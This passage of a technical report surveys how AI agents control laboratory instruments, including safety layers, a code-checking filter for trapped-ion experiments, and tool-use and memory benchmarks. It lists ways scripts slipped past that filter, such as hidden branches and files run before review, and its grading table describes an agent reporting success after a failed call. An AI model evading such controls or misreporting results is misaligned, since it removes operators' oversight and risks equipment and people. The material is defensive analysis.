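A description written for a model can help in that situation by explaining that an arm is heavy, that a liquid foams or that one step must come before another, none of which follows from a list of commands and types. But this does not require a new way of sending commands. *LAP* itself adds safety classes, physical limits and calibration data to an existing web standard for describing devices, and someone could probably write similar notes for SiLA 2 instruments. Nobody has yet published a test of whether agents make fewer mistakes with MHS than with SiLA 2 and a good manual.

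Robot libraries work at a higher level. In Strands Robots, a library that AWS supports, `Robot("ur10e")` starts a simulated robotic arm that an agent can use as a tool. Adding `mode="real"` makes the same code move a physical arm. This is convenient for developers, but operators should probably not let the agent set that argument. Strands Agents' *Robots working together* describes a network that robots can join, off by default, where agents can find them and exchange messages. Developers can choose between a direct local connection and Amazon's cloud, and a pre-release version adds MHS as a third option. Hugging Face is also adding MHS support to LeRobot, its open-source robotics library, so both projects treat MHS as a way to reach devices rather than as a competitor.

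### Where safety is enforced

A model can overlook or misread a limit in a reference file, so other software or hardware has to enforce it. There are several places to do this:

| Mechanism | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Limit in the driver | Refuse a laser power above the maximum | A command that bypasses the driver |
| Interlock | Cut the laser's power when its enclosure opens | A hazard that no sensor detects |
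| Emergency stop | Halt all motion at once | Damage that happens before anyone uses it |
| Simulation | Run a script on a software copy of the equipment | Behaviour that the copy does not reproduce |
| Check on written code | Reject a script that starts other programs | The same operation written in an unfamiliar way |
| Human approval | Ask before switching off a vacuum pump | A mistake the person does not notice |

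MBF Bioscience is testing an MHS driver for ScanImage, its software for laser-scanning microscopes. The driver checks an entire configuration before it prepares the microscope to record. This matters because settings that are safe alone can be harmful together, such as high laser power and a slow scan. During a recording, an agent can change only a short list of settings. An emergency stop goes straight to the hardware instead of waiting behind other commands. Customers cannot get the driver yet.

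A driver can also omit dangerous operations altogether. *PACE-SIMS* (2026) describes an agent that supervises a mass spectrometer, which analyses a sample by wearing away its surface. A state machine, a program with a fixed set of states and permitted steps between them, enforces limits on motion and the number of scans. The agent cannot invoke an operation that the instrument's software does not offer. Building this layer took most of the work. Even a "read" operation can do harm, since each measurement here destroys part of the sample.

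MBF Bioscience, Strands Agents and QuEra, a quantum computing company, say that MHS devices declare their limits, interlocks and emergency stops. Declaring an interlock tells the agent that it exists, but a switch or circuit still has to block the unsafe action. An interlock wired into the equipment, unlike one written into the driver, keeps working if the driver crashes. The fleet-wide emergency stop in Strands Robots is a message that an agent can send over the network. This is a useful extra, but it depends on a working connection and on the agent recognising the emergency. Zhu and Cai therefore call for interlocks certified for the device and emergency stops that do not depend on the model.

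Designs that rely on human approval differ in how often they require it. With instrMCP, described in *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026), an experimentalist must use a dialog box to approve an agent's writes to instruments. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), a researcher approves each campaign of measurements once, including its budget, injection volume and permitted wells, and an emergency stop overrides that approval. Approving every write gives closer control, but an overnight run stops if nobody answers, and a person who has approved hundreds of writes has probably stopped reading the requests. For routine measurements, one approval per campaign seems better, provided that software enforces the approved values. In *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026), physicists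 similarly configured and checked a safety agent during setup, with preset limits on voltage and power.

These limits mainly protect equipment and people. An agent that stays within them all can still ruin an experiment, as with the enzyme heated to 80 °C. elmerdata.ai argues that laboratories should decide separately whether an agent may judge a result, use up another plate or change an experiment's conditions.

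Some of these limits may have legal consequences in Europe. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, covers AI-based safety functions for the first time. TNW's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* suggests that anyone who writes an MHS file limiting a robotic arm's speed may have written a regulated safety component. That may be right, but the new AI provisions would not obviously apply to ordinary code that compares a speed with a fixed number, because such code is not AI.

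### A safety gate for trapped-ion experiments

A driver can check commands one at a time, but an agent that writes its own programs may produce thousands of commands in a single script. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for this case, built at Duke University and the University of Maryland. The experiments use electric fields to hold charged atoms in place and lasers to cool and control them. ARTIQ, the control system, times the signals to the nanosecond. The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, writes new ARTIQ programs in Python instead of choosing from a library of routines.

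The agent can reach the equipment only through a separate program called the safety filter, which treats a script as follows:

1. The agent submits the script through an MCP tool call.
2. The filter parses the code and looks for forbidden calls and imports, such as those that would let the script start other programs on the computer.
3. If it finds none, it runs the script in a simulator on another computer. The simulator lists every operation the script would perform, including each frequency, amplitude, voltage and pulse.
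4. The filter compares each operation with the limits that the operator has set for that device. One value outside its limit blocks the whole script. If the simulator cannot reach a clear result, the script goes to a person.
5. If everything passes, the filter issues a token tied to the exact contents of that call. The token works once.
6. The filter forwards the call, ARTIQ runs the script and the agent receives the results. A log that only accepts new entries records the call and the decision.

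The filter also stores a hash of each approved script so that it can skip the simulation if the agent submits the same script again. Skipping it is risky if the operator has since lowered a limit, because the old approval remains valid until the operator cancels it by hand.

The agent needs a token from a person for actions that could do irreversible harm, such as switching off the trap's radio-frequency field, which would lose all the ions. It also needs a token to use instruments outside the simulation, such as a waveform generator that corrects the magnetic field. The operator blocks some hardware completely. The filter rejects any script that operates the valve that lets oxygen into the vacuum chamber. The oven that supplies atoms has a separate power supply, and the agent has no connection to it.

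The simulator handles programs that react to measurements poorly because it assumes that the light detector always counts zero photons. If a script says "if the count is above 5, raise the laser power to maximum", the simulated count never exceeds 5, so the dangerous command never reaches the filter. Checking every possible path soon becomes impractical, because a program with n yes-or-no measurements can have up to 2ⁿ paths, or about a million when n is 20. The filter is therefore meant to reject scripts that branch on a measurement. The calibrations at Duke did not need such branches, since each script fixed all its operations before it read any result.

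Wang and colleagues tested the filter on the Maryland system with 1,932 scripts and about 250 further tests of its internal workings. The filter approved all 631 scripts that were realistic calibration programs. In the remaining scripts, it rejected every direct attempt to exceed a configured limit, including attempts that did so gradually by repeating a loop. No attempt to reuse a token or alter the log succeeded.

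Wang and colleagues attribute the lack of false rejections to the filter's fixed rules, which involve no language model. Fixed rules guarantee that the same script always gets the same verdict, but that verdict can still be wrong. Even if the 631 scripts are typical, the result is compatible with a false rejection rate of up to about 0.5%. The scripts may also be easy cases, because they all call devices directly by name.

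Some scripts did get past the filter. QLab's *Can large language models (LLMs) safely run quantum experiments?*, the Maryland laboratory's summary, states that it correctly blocked every unsafe or disallowed request. This is true only if one leaves out the gaps that Wang and colleagues list separately:

- A script can disguise a forbidden operation, for instance by hiding a branch behind several variables.
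- The simulator does not reproduce every feature of the devices, so the real hardware may behave differently.
- A tool that scans the agent's files can run one of them before the filter has reviewed it.

Wang and colleagues plan to replace the list of forbidden code with a list of permitted code, which would reject anything not on it. That seems a good tradeoff here, since the ordinary calibration scripts used a narrow range of code and all the disguised ones went outside it.

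The paper is inconsistent about undeclared devices. It says that the filter blocks a script that uses a device with no configured limits and refers it to a person, but its summary of the tests says that channels the operator has not declared are out of scope and pass. Anyone who adopts the design should test how the filter handles undeclared devices before connecting equipment that could be damaged.

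The filter also doesn't check whether an experiment makes sense. A script can sweep a laser through the wrong frequencies and still pass every check, as long as each frequency is within the set limit.

### Why fast control runs without the model

A robot that grasps objects at high speed may need to correct its movement 500 to 1,000 times a second. *Don't Prompt Your Agents. Equip Them* (2026) puts one cycle of a prompted model at 10 to 40 seconds, in which time the robot would need 5,000 to 40,000 corrections. An arm moving at a quarter of a metre per second would travel 2.5 metres during the shortest of these cycles. Faster models will narrow the gap, but their response times also vary, and a control loop needs corrections at regular intervals.

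For this reason, the model usually chooses goals and settings while a simpler controller does the fast work. A common type is the PID controller, which could keep the heating block at its target. If e(t) is the difference between the target and the measured temperature, the controller sets the heater's power to

u(t) = K_p e(t) + K_i ∫ e(t) dt + K_d de(t)/dt.

The first term responds to the current error, the second to the accumulated error and the third to how quickly the error is changing. The controller can compute these terms many times a second. An agent can spend minutes or hours choosing K_p, K_i and K_d, testing each choice and reading the results. QuEra's agent tuned 12 such settings for a laser this way.

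Agents can also write the program that makes the decisions. While testing MHS, Claude adjusted a laser, used a camera to see how the beam moved, and repeated this until it had learned to align the laser. It then wrote a script that aligned the laser with a single command. QuEra also restores a laser to its correct frequency using conventional software that an agent wrote and that runs without a model.

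A fixed program is faster and cheaper to run than an agent, and engineers can read it, keep old versions and test the exact code that will operate the machine. But it can handle only situations its author anticipated. If someone replaces a mirror or a part wears out, the program may keep using settings that no longer work, so it needs its own limits and a test after every change to the equipment.

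*PACE-SIMS* argues for keeping an agent available during a run. If a measurement uses up the specimen, nobody can repeat it to correct an error. An agent may also notice a problem that the program's author did not foresee. The state machine can still control the instrument while the agent checks the data at fixed points in the run.

The trapped-ion filter is least helpful with fast programs that must react to what they measure. M-Labs, which develops ARTIQ, notes that quantum error correction requires very fast responses to measurements. A model is too slow to choose those responses during the experiment, and the filter cannot check every branch of a program that chooses them. For now, a person has to review such a program before it runs.

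## Benchmark tests of tool use

A laboratory deciding whether to let an agent run its instruments needs to know how often the agent finishes a job correctly. Most such figures come from benchmarks and depend heavily on how the grader decides that a job is finished.

### How graders score a run

Suppose the biologist asks an agent to move a plate-reader booking from Monday to Tuesday at 10:00. A grader can look for a reference call, here `move_booking` with the right booking number and time. It can ignore the calls and compare the final calendar with the one the task should produce. Or a person or another model can read the transcript, the full record of messages, calls and results, and judge it against written criteria. These methods can disagree:

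| What the agent did | Reference call | Final state | Transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called `move_booking`, got the reply "slot taken" and reported success | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Deleted the Monday booking and created one for Tuesday | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Deleted a colleague's booking by mistake, recreated it, then called `move_booking` correctly | Pass | Pass | Fail |

In the last run, the colleague may have received a cancellation notice and made other plans, which the final calendar does not show.

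Many tasks only require looking something up, so there is no changed state to check. The grader can compare the agent's answer with a stored one, but stored answers go out of date and some were wrong from the start. A model that judges transcripts handles variety better, but it can miss errors in the tool outputs. The rubric in *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), for example, awards 9 or 10 points if tool outputs support at least 90% of the agent's final claims, so an agent that accurately repeats a faulty plate reading would still get a top score.

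### Benchmarks on MCP servers

Benchmark scores quickly become outdated. In the original studies, as Zhu and Cai recount, the best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41% of the tasks in WebArena, a set of websites built for testing, while people completed 78.24%. In OSWorld, which tests the use of desktop software, the best agent scored below 12.2% and people scored 72.4%. Developers have since reported substantial gains in computer use. The customer-service benchmark tau-bench, from 2024, is still influential for its method, which compares the final state of a database with the correct one and measures whether an agent succeeds every time it repeats a task.

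Newer benchmarks connect agents to real MCP servers. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,000 tasks written by human experts. For each task, the agent sees 6 to 37 tools and needs about four of them, but the prompt doesn't indicate which. A judge model grades only the final answer, marking each required fact as fulfilled, partly fulfilled or missing. An answer passes with 75% of the marks, so it can omit one fact out of four, which is lenient if that fact is essential.

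Meta's Muse Spark scored highest, at 82.2%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 79.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 78.2%, but the three margins of error overlap. When Bandi and colleagues compared three judge models, a given agent's score differed by 2.1 to 4.6 points depending on the judge, about as much as the 4-point gap between first and third place.

An automated diagnosis of roughly 6,900 failures attributed 63.3% to problems such as misunderstanding the task, stopping too soon or combining results wrongly, rather than to the format of a call. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview stopped too soon in 42.8% of its failures. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely did so, but a quarter of its failures came from combining results wrongly. OpenAI's o3 Pro, an older reasoning model, made no tool call in 40.1% of its failures.

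*DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev et al., 2026) tested 24 models on 750 tasks and counted a task as solved only if all three attempts succeeded. To create each task, an agent pursued a goal on live servers. When it succeeded, a model reduced the run to the effects that a solution must produce. The benchmark uses fixed rules to check each new transcript for those effects. A model can use any tool on a list of equivalents, but a forbidden action, such as deleting the wrong record, can fail the run outright.

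The agents in this test work with recorded server replies because live data change. When Kamiński and colleagues repeated the original calls, only 33% of the recorded effects came back identical. Almost all the rest still worked but returned something different. With recordings, however, an agent gets an error if it takes a valid route that the original run never took. Human reviewers agreed with about 95% of the passes they checked but with only 74% of verdicts overall, so the grader fails many runs that people would accept.

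Alibaba's Qwen3.7-max came first with 51.2%, and the weakest small model scored 7.2%. Average success across all models fell from 39% on tasks that need one or two tools in sequence to 13% on tasks that need five or more. Of all the tasks, 31% were not solved by any model, but some of those were faulty. In 104 of the 750 tasks, the original run did not consistently pass its own checks, and excluding these tasks raised every model's score by about six points.

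GLM-5.1, an open model, led Claude Haiku 4.5 by much more on MCP-Atlas than on DynamicMCPBench. It scored 75.6% to Haiku's 40.2% on MCP-Atlas, a gap of 35 points, and 50.3% to 41.1% on DynamicMCPBench, a gap of 9. Even the smaller gap may overstate GLM-5.1's lead, because it scored 71.9% on tasks that its own model family had helped create and 46.4% on the others. Neither study included GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so the best agents available in December 2026 probably do better on both benchmarks.

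Bandi and colleagues also compare their benchmark with several smaller ones that use real servers:

| Benchmark | Servers | Tools | Tasks | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | 36 | 220 | 1,000 | Model checks facts in the answer |
| DynamicMCPBench | 121 | 1,168 | 750 | Fixed rules check effects in the transcript |
| MCP-Universe | 11 | 133 | 231 | Programs check format and content, some against live data |
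| MCPMark | 5 | About 50 | 127 | Verification scripts |
| Toolathlon | 32 | 604 | 108 | Verification scripts |
| MCP-Bench | 28 | 250 | 104 | Model gives an overall judgement |
| LiveMCPBench | 70 | 527 | 95 | Model gives an overall judgement |

Benchmarks with more tasks can detect smaller differences between models. If an agent solves half the tasks, the 95% margin of error is about 9 points either way with 108 tasks and about 3 points with 1,000. A verification script written for one task can check details that a general-purpose judge might miss, but such scripts take a lot of work to write, which helps explain why the benchmarks that use them are small.

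*MCPAgentBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines real tool definitions with simulated tools to avoid using live servers. This makes tests easier to repeat, but simulated tools may omit the rate limits and temporary errors that agents encounter on real servers.

Some benchmarks also discourage behaviour that a laboratory would want. *MCPEvol-Bench* instructs the agent not to ask the user questions. Kamiński and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can fail one of their tasks by asking a sensible question. If the biologist has two plates with similar labels, an agent that asks which to use is safer than one that guesses, but it may score lower.

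### Eight successes in a row

Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time and the laboratory runs the same job on eight plates. If the runs are independent, the chance that all eight succeed is

0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43, or 43%.

Independence means that a failure on one plate does not make a failure on the next any more or less likely. But some jobs are much harder for an agent than others. Suppose the agent always succeeds at 90% of the jobs in a large pool and always fails at the other 10%. Its average success rate is still 90%. If the biologist picks one job at random and repeats it eight times, the chance of eight successes is also 90%. If the biologist picks eight different jobs at random, the chance is 43% again.

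More generally, if p is the agent's success rate on a particular task and E is the average over tasks, then

E[p⁸] ≥ (E[p])⁸.

Differences between tasks therefore make a run of successes on one task more likely than the simple calculation suggests. They also make retrying less useful. If failures were independent, a second attempt would succeed after nine out of ten failed runs, but in the imagined pool it would always fail again.

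Real agents fall between these extremes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports results for OpenAI's GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance of success on each attempt at the mixed tasks, its overall success rate would be 50%, and it would complete about 33% of all the tasks eight times in a row. That figure would be 0.4% if every attempt at every task had an independent 50% chance of success.

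DynamicMCPBench shows the same pattern. The strongest models' success rates were 7 to 8 percentage points higher on a single attempt than on all three. Qwen3.7-max solved 51% of tasks on all three attempts, which implies a single-attempt rate of about 59%. If every attempt at every task had an independent 59% chance of success, the model would have solved only about 20% of tasks all three times. When one attempt succeeded, the other two also succeeded about 87% of the time. Every attempt in this test received the same recorded data, so results would probably vary more between attempts on live servers.

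Failures can also share a cause outside the agent. If the booking server goes down overnight, every job that depends on it may fail, no matter how reliable it was in testing. Neither the 90% average nor a set of recorded replies measures how often this happens.

A short series of successes is weak evidence of high reliability, even if the trials are independent. An agent with a true success rate of 69% would succeed in eight out of eight trials about 5% of the time. To rule out a rate below 99% with the same confidence, a laboratory would need around 300 consecutive successes.

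### Same model, different interface

Kamiński and colleagues repeated their tasks with the necessary tools hidden in a catalogue of 1,168. Success fell by 16 to 23 points from the normal setup, where the agent sees the tools it needs and a fixed set of distractors. The models' scores also moved closer together, which suggests that all of them had trouble finding the right tool. In MCP-Atlas, which gives agents short lists of tools, choosing the wrong tool accounted for only 9.0% of failures.

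A long list of tools also lengthens the prompt. The heater tool's definition takes up roughly 100 tokens, so 1,168 definitions of that length would add about 117,000 tokens before the biologist asked for anything. In the normal setup, the models that Kamiński and colleagues tested used between 3,400 and 25,700 prompt tokens per attempt. Using more tokens did not reliably help, and models with similar prompt sizes differed by more than 20 points in success.

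Searching for tools on demand avoids most of this overhead, but the agent cannot call a tool that the search misses. *From Language to Action* (2026) argues that finding the right tool among many unclear descriptions is often as much of a bottleneck as using it. Kamiński and colleagues cite a study by Hasan and colleagues that found at least one defect in 97% of MCP tool descriptions. Some of these defects may be harmless, so the figure does not show how many tasks fail because of them, but a vague description could hurt both the search and the model's choice of tool.

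Calling tools from code mainly saves tokens, and a rough calculation shows how many. Suppose the initial prompt has b tokens and each typed call, with its result, adds r more. The model reads the whole history again at each step, so a task with n calls in sequence uses

T = (n + 1)b + r · n(n + 1)/2

input tokens in total. If an agent reads 96 wells one at a time, with b = 2,000 and r = 100, the total is about 660,000. A short program that reads every well and returns only the average might add 300 tokens, for a total of about 4,300. Caching can make the repeated text cheaper, but the model still has to take it into account.

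The comparison depends on the design of the tools. If the plate reader's server returned all 96 readings in one 1,000-token response, the total would be only 5,000 tokens. Code would then save little on this task, though it would still do the averaging without relying on the model's arithmetic.

*From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) compares typed tool calls with code execution on ten of MCP-Bench's 28 servers. It counts each typed call and the reasoning that follows it as one turn, so a program that combines many calls should need fewer turns. Three judges, all using GPT-4o, assess the quality of the work. They may make the same errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between judges based on different models.

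### METR's time horizons

METR describes an agent's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. Human experts first attempt the tasks, or someone estimates how long they would take. METR then runs an agent on each task several times and fits a curve, which one can write as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the time a human needs, P(t) is the agent's predicted chance of success, and β controls how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The horizon measures how hard a task is for people, not how long the agent works or can safely be left alone. When agents succeed at a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people.

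In January, METR (2026) acknowledged that its suite contained relatively few tasks that challenged the latest models, and by May it considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) added much longer tasks to address this. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

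The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours. Such errors are a real concern because the human times in the November suite are mostly estimates, as Faisal notes.

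Tenfold increases in time horizon can represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

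A 50% horizon does not show how long a task a model can complete reliably. According to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%. These two points give β ≈ 0.8. Extending the same curve to 99% success would give a horizon of about half a minute, though only as an illustration. METR does not publish 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result considerably. If GPT-5's ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons still held, a 50% horizon of 40 hours would correspond to about 7 hours at 80%.

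Most of METR's tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and they have clear goals and automatic grading. The November report also included a few tasks that require judgement. In one, agents had to design an AI evaluation that METR could use in its own research. METR's staff judged none of the designs good enough, although Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 came close, with a rating of "borderline above the bar". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An agent might therefore be much more reliable at writing the code for the biologist's analysis than at choosing which experiment to run next.

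In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to calculate 80% horizons on real work that are 33 and 41 times shorter than estimates extrapolated from METR's chart for comparable models. Some of the difference may come from vague or impossible requests, since employees do not choose their work to make a fair test, and the extrapolation adds uncertainty. The comparison is a good reason for a laboratory to test an agent on its own work before relying on a benchmark horizon, though it does not show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly.

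## Benchmark tests of memory

In a memory test, an agent learns something in one session and needs it in a later one, after the harness has cleared the context. The score depends on what the memory system saved and retrieved, and on how the model used it. Most tool-use benchmarks don't test memory across sessions, because they give the agent everything it needs within one session.

### What the tests ask

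Most tests cover some of five abilities. In the biologist's laboratory, one item of each kind could look like this:

| Ability | Earlier sessions | Test | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | The biologist keeps the protein standards in the second fridge | "Where are the standards?" | The second fridge |
| Update | The pipetting speed was 50, then 25 from 10 November | "Dispense the reagent" | Dispense at 25 |
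| Order | A technician calibrated the plate reader on 3 November and changed its lamp on the 5th | "Has anyone calibrated it since the lamp change?" | No |
| Abstention | Nobody mentioned who supplied the pump | "Who supplied the pump?" | There is no record |
| Experience | Two reagents foamed until the agent slowed the pump | "Dispense this new, similar reagent" | Start slowly |

Published items look much the same. Zep, the company behind the memory service of the same name, shows part of a LongMemEval benchmark item about past events. The item's answer lists events with their dates, including the order on 20 February 2023 of a customised phone case for a friend's birthday.

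Other benchmarks grade the agent's actions instead of its answers. *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) presents MERIT, in which, for example, a customer agrees to a partial refund and later renegotiates the amount. The agent passes only if it pays the latest figure. *MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) links whole tasks together. An agent that has bought a 75-inch television may later have to choose a stand, and must remember the television's size to reject a stand that is only 50 inches long.

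### LongMemEval, LoCoMo and their successors

LoCoMo, from 2024, has ten long conversations between two people and 1,986 questions about them. LongMemEval, from 2025, has 500 questions, each with a history of about 115,000 tokens of chat between a user and an assistant. A larger version has about 1.5 million tokens per question. In *Harness the Memory*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 52 memory systems and found that these two benchmarks made up 62% of the benchmark tests the systems' developers reported.

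Scores on LongMemEval and LoCoMo are now high. Mem0's *State of AI Agent Memory 2026* reports 94.4% and 92.5%, respectively, for the company's system, and Zep reports 90.2% and 94.7% for its own.

LoCoMo can no longer distinguish between good systems. *Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026) cites an audit by Penfield Labs that found 99 errors in the reference answers to 1,540 of its questions, or 6.4%. Under a strict grader, a system that answered every question correctly would score about 93.6%, which is below Zep's score. However, the grader in the audit accepted 63% of deliberately wrong answers.

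Newer benchmarks use longer histories or require actions. *LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on websites they have worked on, including the sites' layouts, procedures and recurring problems. Spencer first wrote a timeline of facts for each fictional user, then had a model turn it into chats and emails, so the answer key does not depend on anyone's reading of the text.

| Benchmark | Size | Best result |
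|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval-V2 | 451 questions, with histories of about 25 or 115 million tokens | 72.5% of questions |
| MemoryArena | 701 tasks with about seven linked subtasks each | 20% of tasks, averaged over five kinds |
| MERIT | Sequences of 4 to 6 sessions in customer support, IT and personal assistance | 80–100% on changed facts, depending on the model and domain |
| Spencer's corpus | 383 questions, with up to nine simulated weeks of history | 93% at nine weeks |

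The low scores on MemoryArena partly reflect the difficulty of its tasks. No system completed a group travel plan, in which each traveller's itinerary has 30 slots, and the mathematics and physics tasks follow derivations from research papers. A model could remember every earlier step and still fail. In *MemGym*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to score memory separately from reasoning and tool use, across coding, research, computer use and tool-use dialogue. They report that memory systems developed for chat transfer poorly to these tasks.

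*IFCMemoryBench* (Du, 2026) found a similar problem in building engineering, where general memory systems often retrieved text on the right topic but had stored the project's facts incompletely. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) comes closest to testing experience as an employer would. It scores professional tasks and lets each harness use its own method for selecting what to keep from earlier ones.

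LongMemEval-V2 suggests that experience is harder for agents to use than facts. On questions about a site's recurring problems, the best overall system scored below 50%. Finding the right records is only part of the difficulty, because a coding agent given only those records still answered just 52% of these questions correctly, compared with 99% of questions about fixed details such as page layouts.

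### Where 63.8% and 49.0% come from

In June 2026, Dey and Viradecha wrote that graph-based memory such as Zep's reached 63.8% on LongMemEval, against 49.0% for flat vector stores. Vectorize's *Mem0 vs Zep (Graphiti)* attributes the same two figures to one independent evaluation with GPT-4o, but they almost certainly come from two separate studies.

The 63.8% is Zep's own result from January 2025, with GPT-4o mini answering the questions. Rasmussen and colleagues reported 71.2% with the larger GPT-4o. The 49.0% matches a result that *Beyond the Context Window* (Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, 2026) reported in March for the open-source version of Mem0. Dey and Viradecha do not cite that study for the number, so the link is an inference, but the benchmark and the type of memory also match.

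| Memory system | Answering model | Score with memory | Same model with the full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zep | GPT-4o mini | 63.8% | 55.4% |
| Zep | GPT-4o | 71.2% | 60.2% |
| Mem0 | GPT-5 mini | 49.0% | 82.4% |

The 15-point gap is weak evidence of how graphs compare with vectors, because the studies used different models, prompts and graders. The last column is more informative. Zep improved on a model that handled long histories badly, but Mem0 discarded information that a newer model could have used.

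Several results have since passed 63.8%. GPT-5 mini did so without a memory system. Zep's score has risen to 90.2%, Vectorize claims 91.4% for its product Hindsight, and Mem0 claims 94.4%. Each of these last three figures comes from the company that sells the system.

The rise in Mem0's score from 49.0% to 94.4% is partly due to different settings. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit used a cheap model to extract facts and gave the answering model about 1,000 tokens of these facts per question, while Mem0 uses about 6,900. Mem0 acknowledges that independent results can vary widely with the model, the configuration and the grading method.

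### Disputes between developers

Zep has received at least four different scores on LoCoMo. According to Atlan's *zep vs mem0*, Zep first claimed 84%, Mem0 corrected this to 58.44%, and Zep replied with 75.14%. *Mem0* (2025), the paper that introduced the rival system, had given Zep 65.99%. Zep attributes that figure to errors in how Mem0's researchers set up Zep's software.

Mem0's correction, which lowered Zep's score from 84% to 58.44%, concerned LoCoMo's adversarial questions, which developers usually leave out. Excluding them removes 446 of the 1,986 questions and leaves 1,540. The difference between the two scores is about 394 answers out of 1,540. If Zep counted its correct answers to the excluded questions but still divided by 1,540, that would explain a gap of this size. It would not explain why Zep and Mem0 still disagree by 17 points after the correction.

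Mem0 and Zep now report similar LoCoMo scores for Mem0, 92.5% and 91.6% respectively. A difference of a few points between vendors' figures is therefore a poor reason to choose either product.

### Reading everything, or searching files

The simplest alternative to a memory system is to put the whole history in the prompt. In Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit's tests, GPT-5 mini scored 92.9% on LoCoMo this way and 57.7% with Mem0. The gap was only 7 points on PersonaMem v2, which tests stable personal details. Extraction preserves these better than one-off remarks.

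This baseline depends heavily on the model. The open model GPT-OSS-120B scored only 48.2% on LongMemEval with the full history. Huang and colleagues got 11% to 19% from three smaller models, probably because the histories approached or exceeded the length those models could handle. The same models scored 48% to 55% with plain vector search.

Keeping only the latest messages takes less computation but works badly. Spencer compared it with a layered memory, which combines a graph of facts with a summary that a model maintains, and gave both the same average number of tokens. On the shorter histories, the latest messages alone scored 73%, the layered memory 97%, and the full history 98%.

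An agent can search files when its history is too long for any prompt. Wu and colleagues saved the records of past web tasks as ordinary files and let OpenAI's coding agent Codex search them. Codex scored 69.3%, against 48.5% for the best standard retrieval baseline. Adding instructions, an index and a search script raised its score to 72.5%. Some of the lead may come from the coding agent's model, GPT-5.4-mini, which is larger than the Qwen3.5-9B used by the retrieval systems. Codex also took about three minutes per question and the improved version about two, while the retrieval baseline took less than a second.

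That delay is acceptable for an agent planning tomorrow's assay but not for one answering a technician at the bench.

### Whether external memory will remain necessary

Some developers expect longer context windows to make memory systems unnecessary. ConvoMem, a study Spencer cites, supports this for short histories, since reading the full history beat retrieval up to about 150 conversations. But a long window replaces only extraction and retrieval, because the transcripts still need to be stored.

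Costs are less favourable to long contexts. Let F be the cost of reading the full history for the first time, c the cost of rereading it at the provider's discount for repeated text, W the cost of building the memory and r the cost of one question to it. The two methods cost the same after

N = (W − F + c) / (c − r)

questions. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit put this at about ten questions for a history of 100,000 tokens, with a saving of 26% after twenty. But providers keep repeated text at the lower price only for a limited time. If the biologist asks one question a week, every reading may cost the full price. Using the study's average costs, two full readings come to 5.9 cents, and building the memory and asking it twice comes to 4.6. The saving is hardly worth a 33-point drop in accuracy if a wrong answer can ruin a plate.

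The comparison changes for much longer histories, such as the 115 million tokens in LongMemEval-V2. At the same price per token, reading them would cost more than $30 per question, even if a model could fit them all in its prompt. Accuracy can also fall long before a prompt reaches that length. In MemoryArena's web searches, where the record of one subtask could exceed 120,000 tokens, GPT-5.1-mini completed 6% of tasks with the full history and 28% with a keyword search over it. Across all five kinds of task, it averaged 16% with the full history, 12% to 14% with dedicated memory systems and 17% to 20% with retrieval.

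Others expect models to remember through continued training, which stores new knowledge in their weights. Huang and colleagues tested one version of this approach on two Qwen models by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on each history. The adapters scored 25% and 29% on LongMemEval, about half the score of vector search. This result is only weak evidence about how better training methods or larger models would perform. Jayaram and colleagues raise the more lasting objection that training a separate set of weights for every user or organisation is impractical. The biologist can also read and correct a stored note, but has no comparable way to correct one fact in a model's weights.

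Training seems better suited to skills that many users share, such as recognising foam, and external storage to local facts that change, such as this month's pipetting speed. A laboratory with a capable model and only a few weeks of conversations could start by giving the model plain transcripts, then add search when they no longer fit in its context window.

### When memory makes an agent worse

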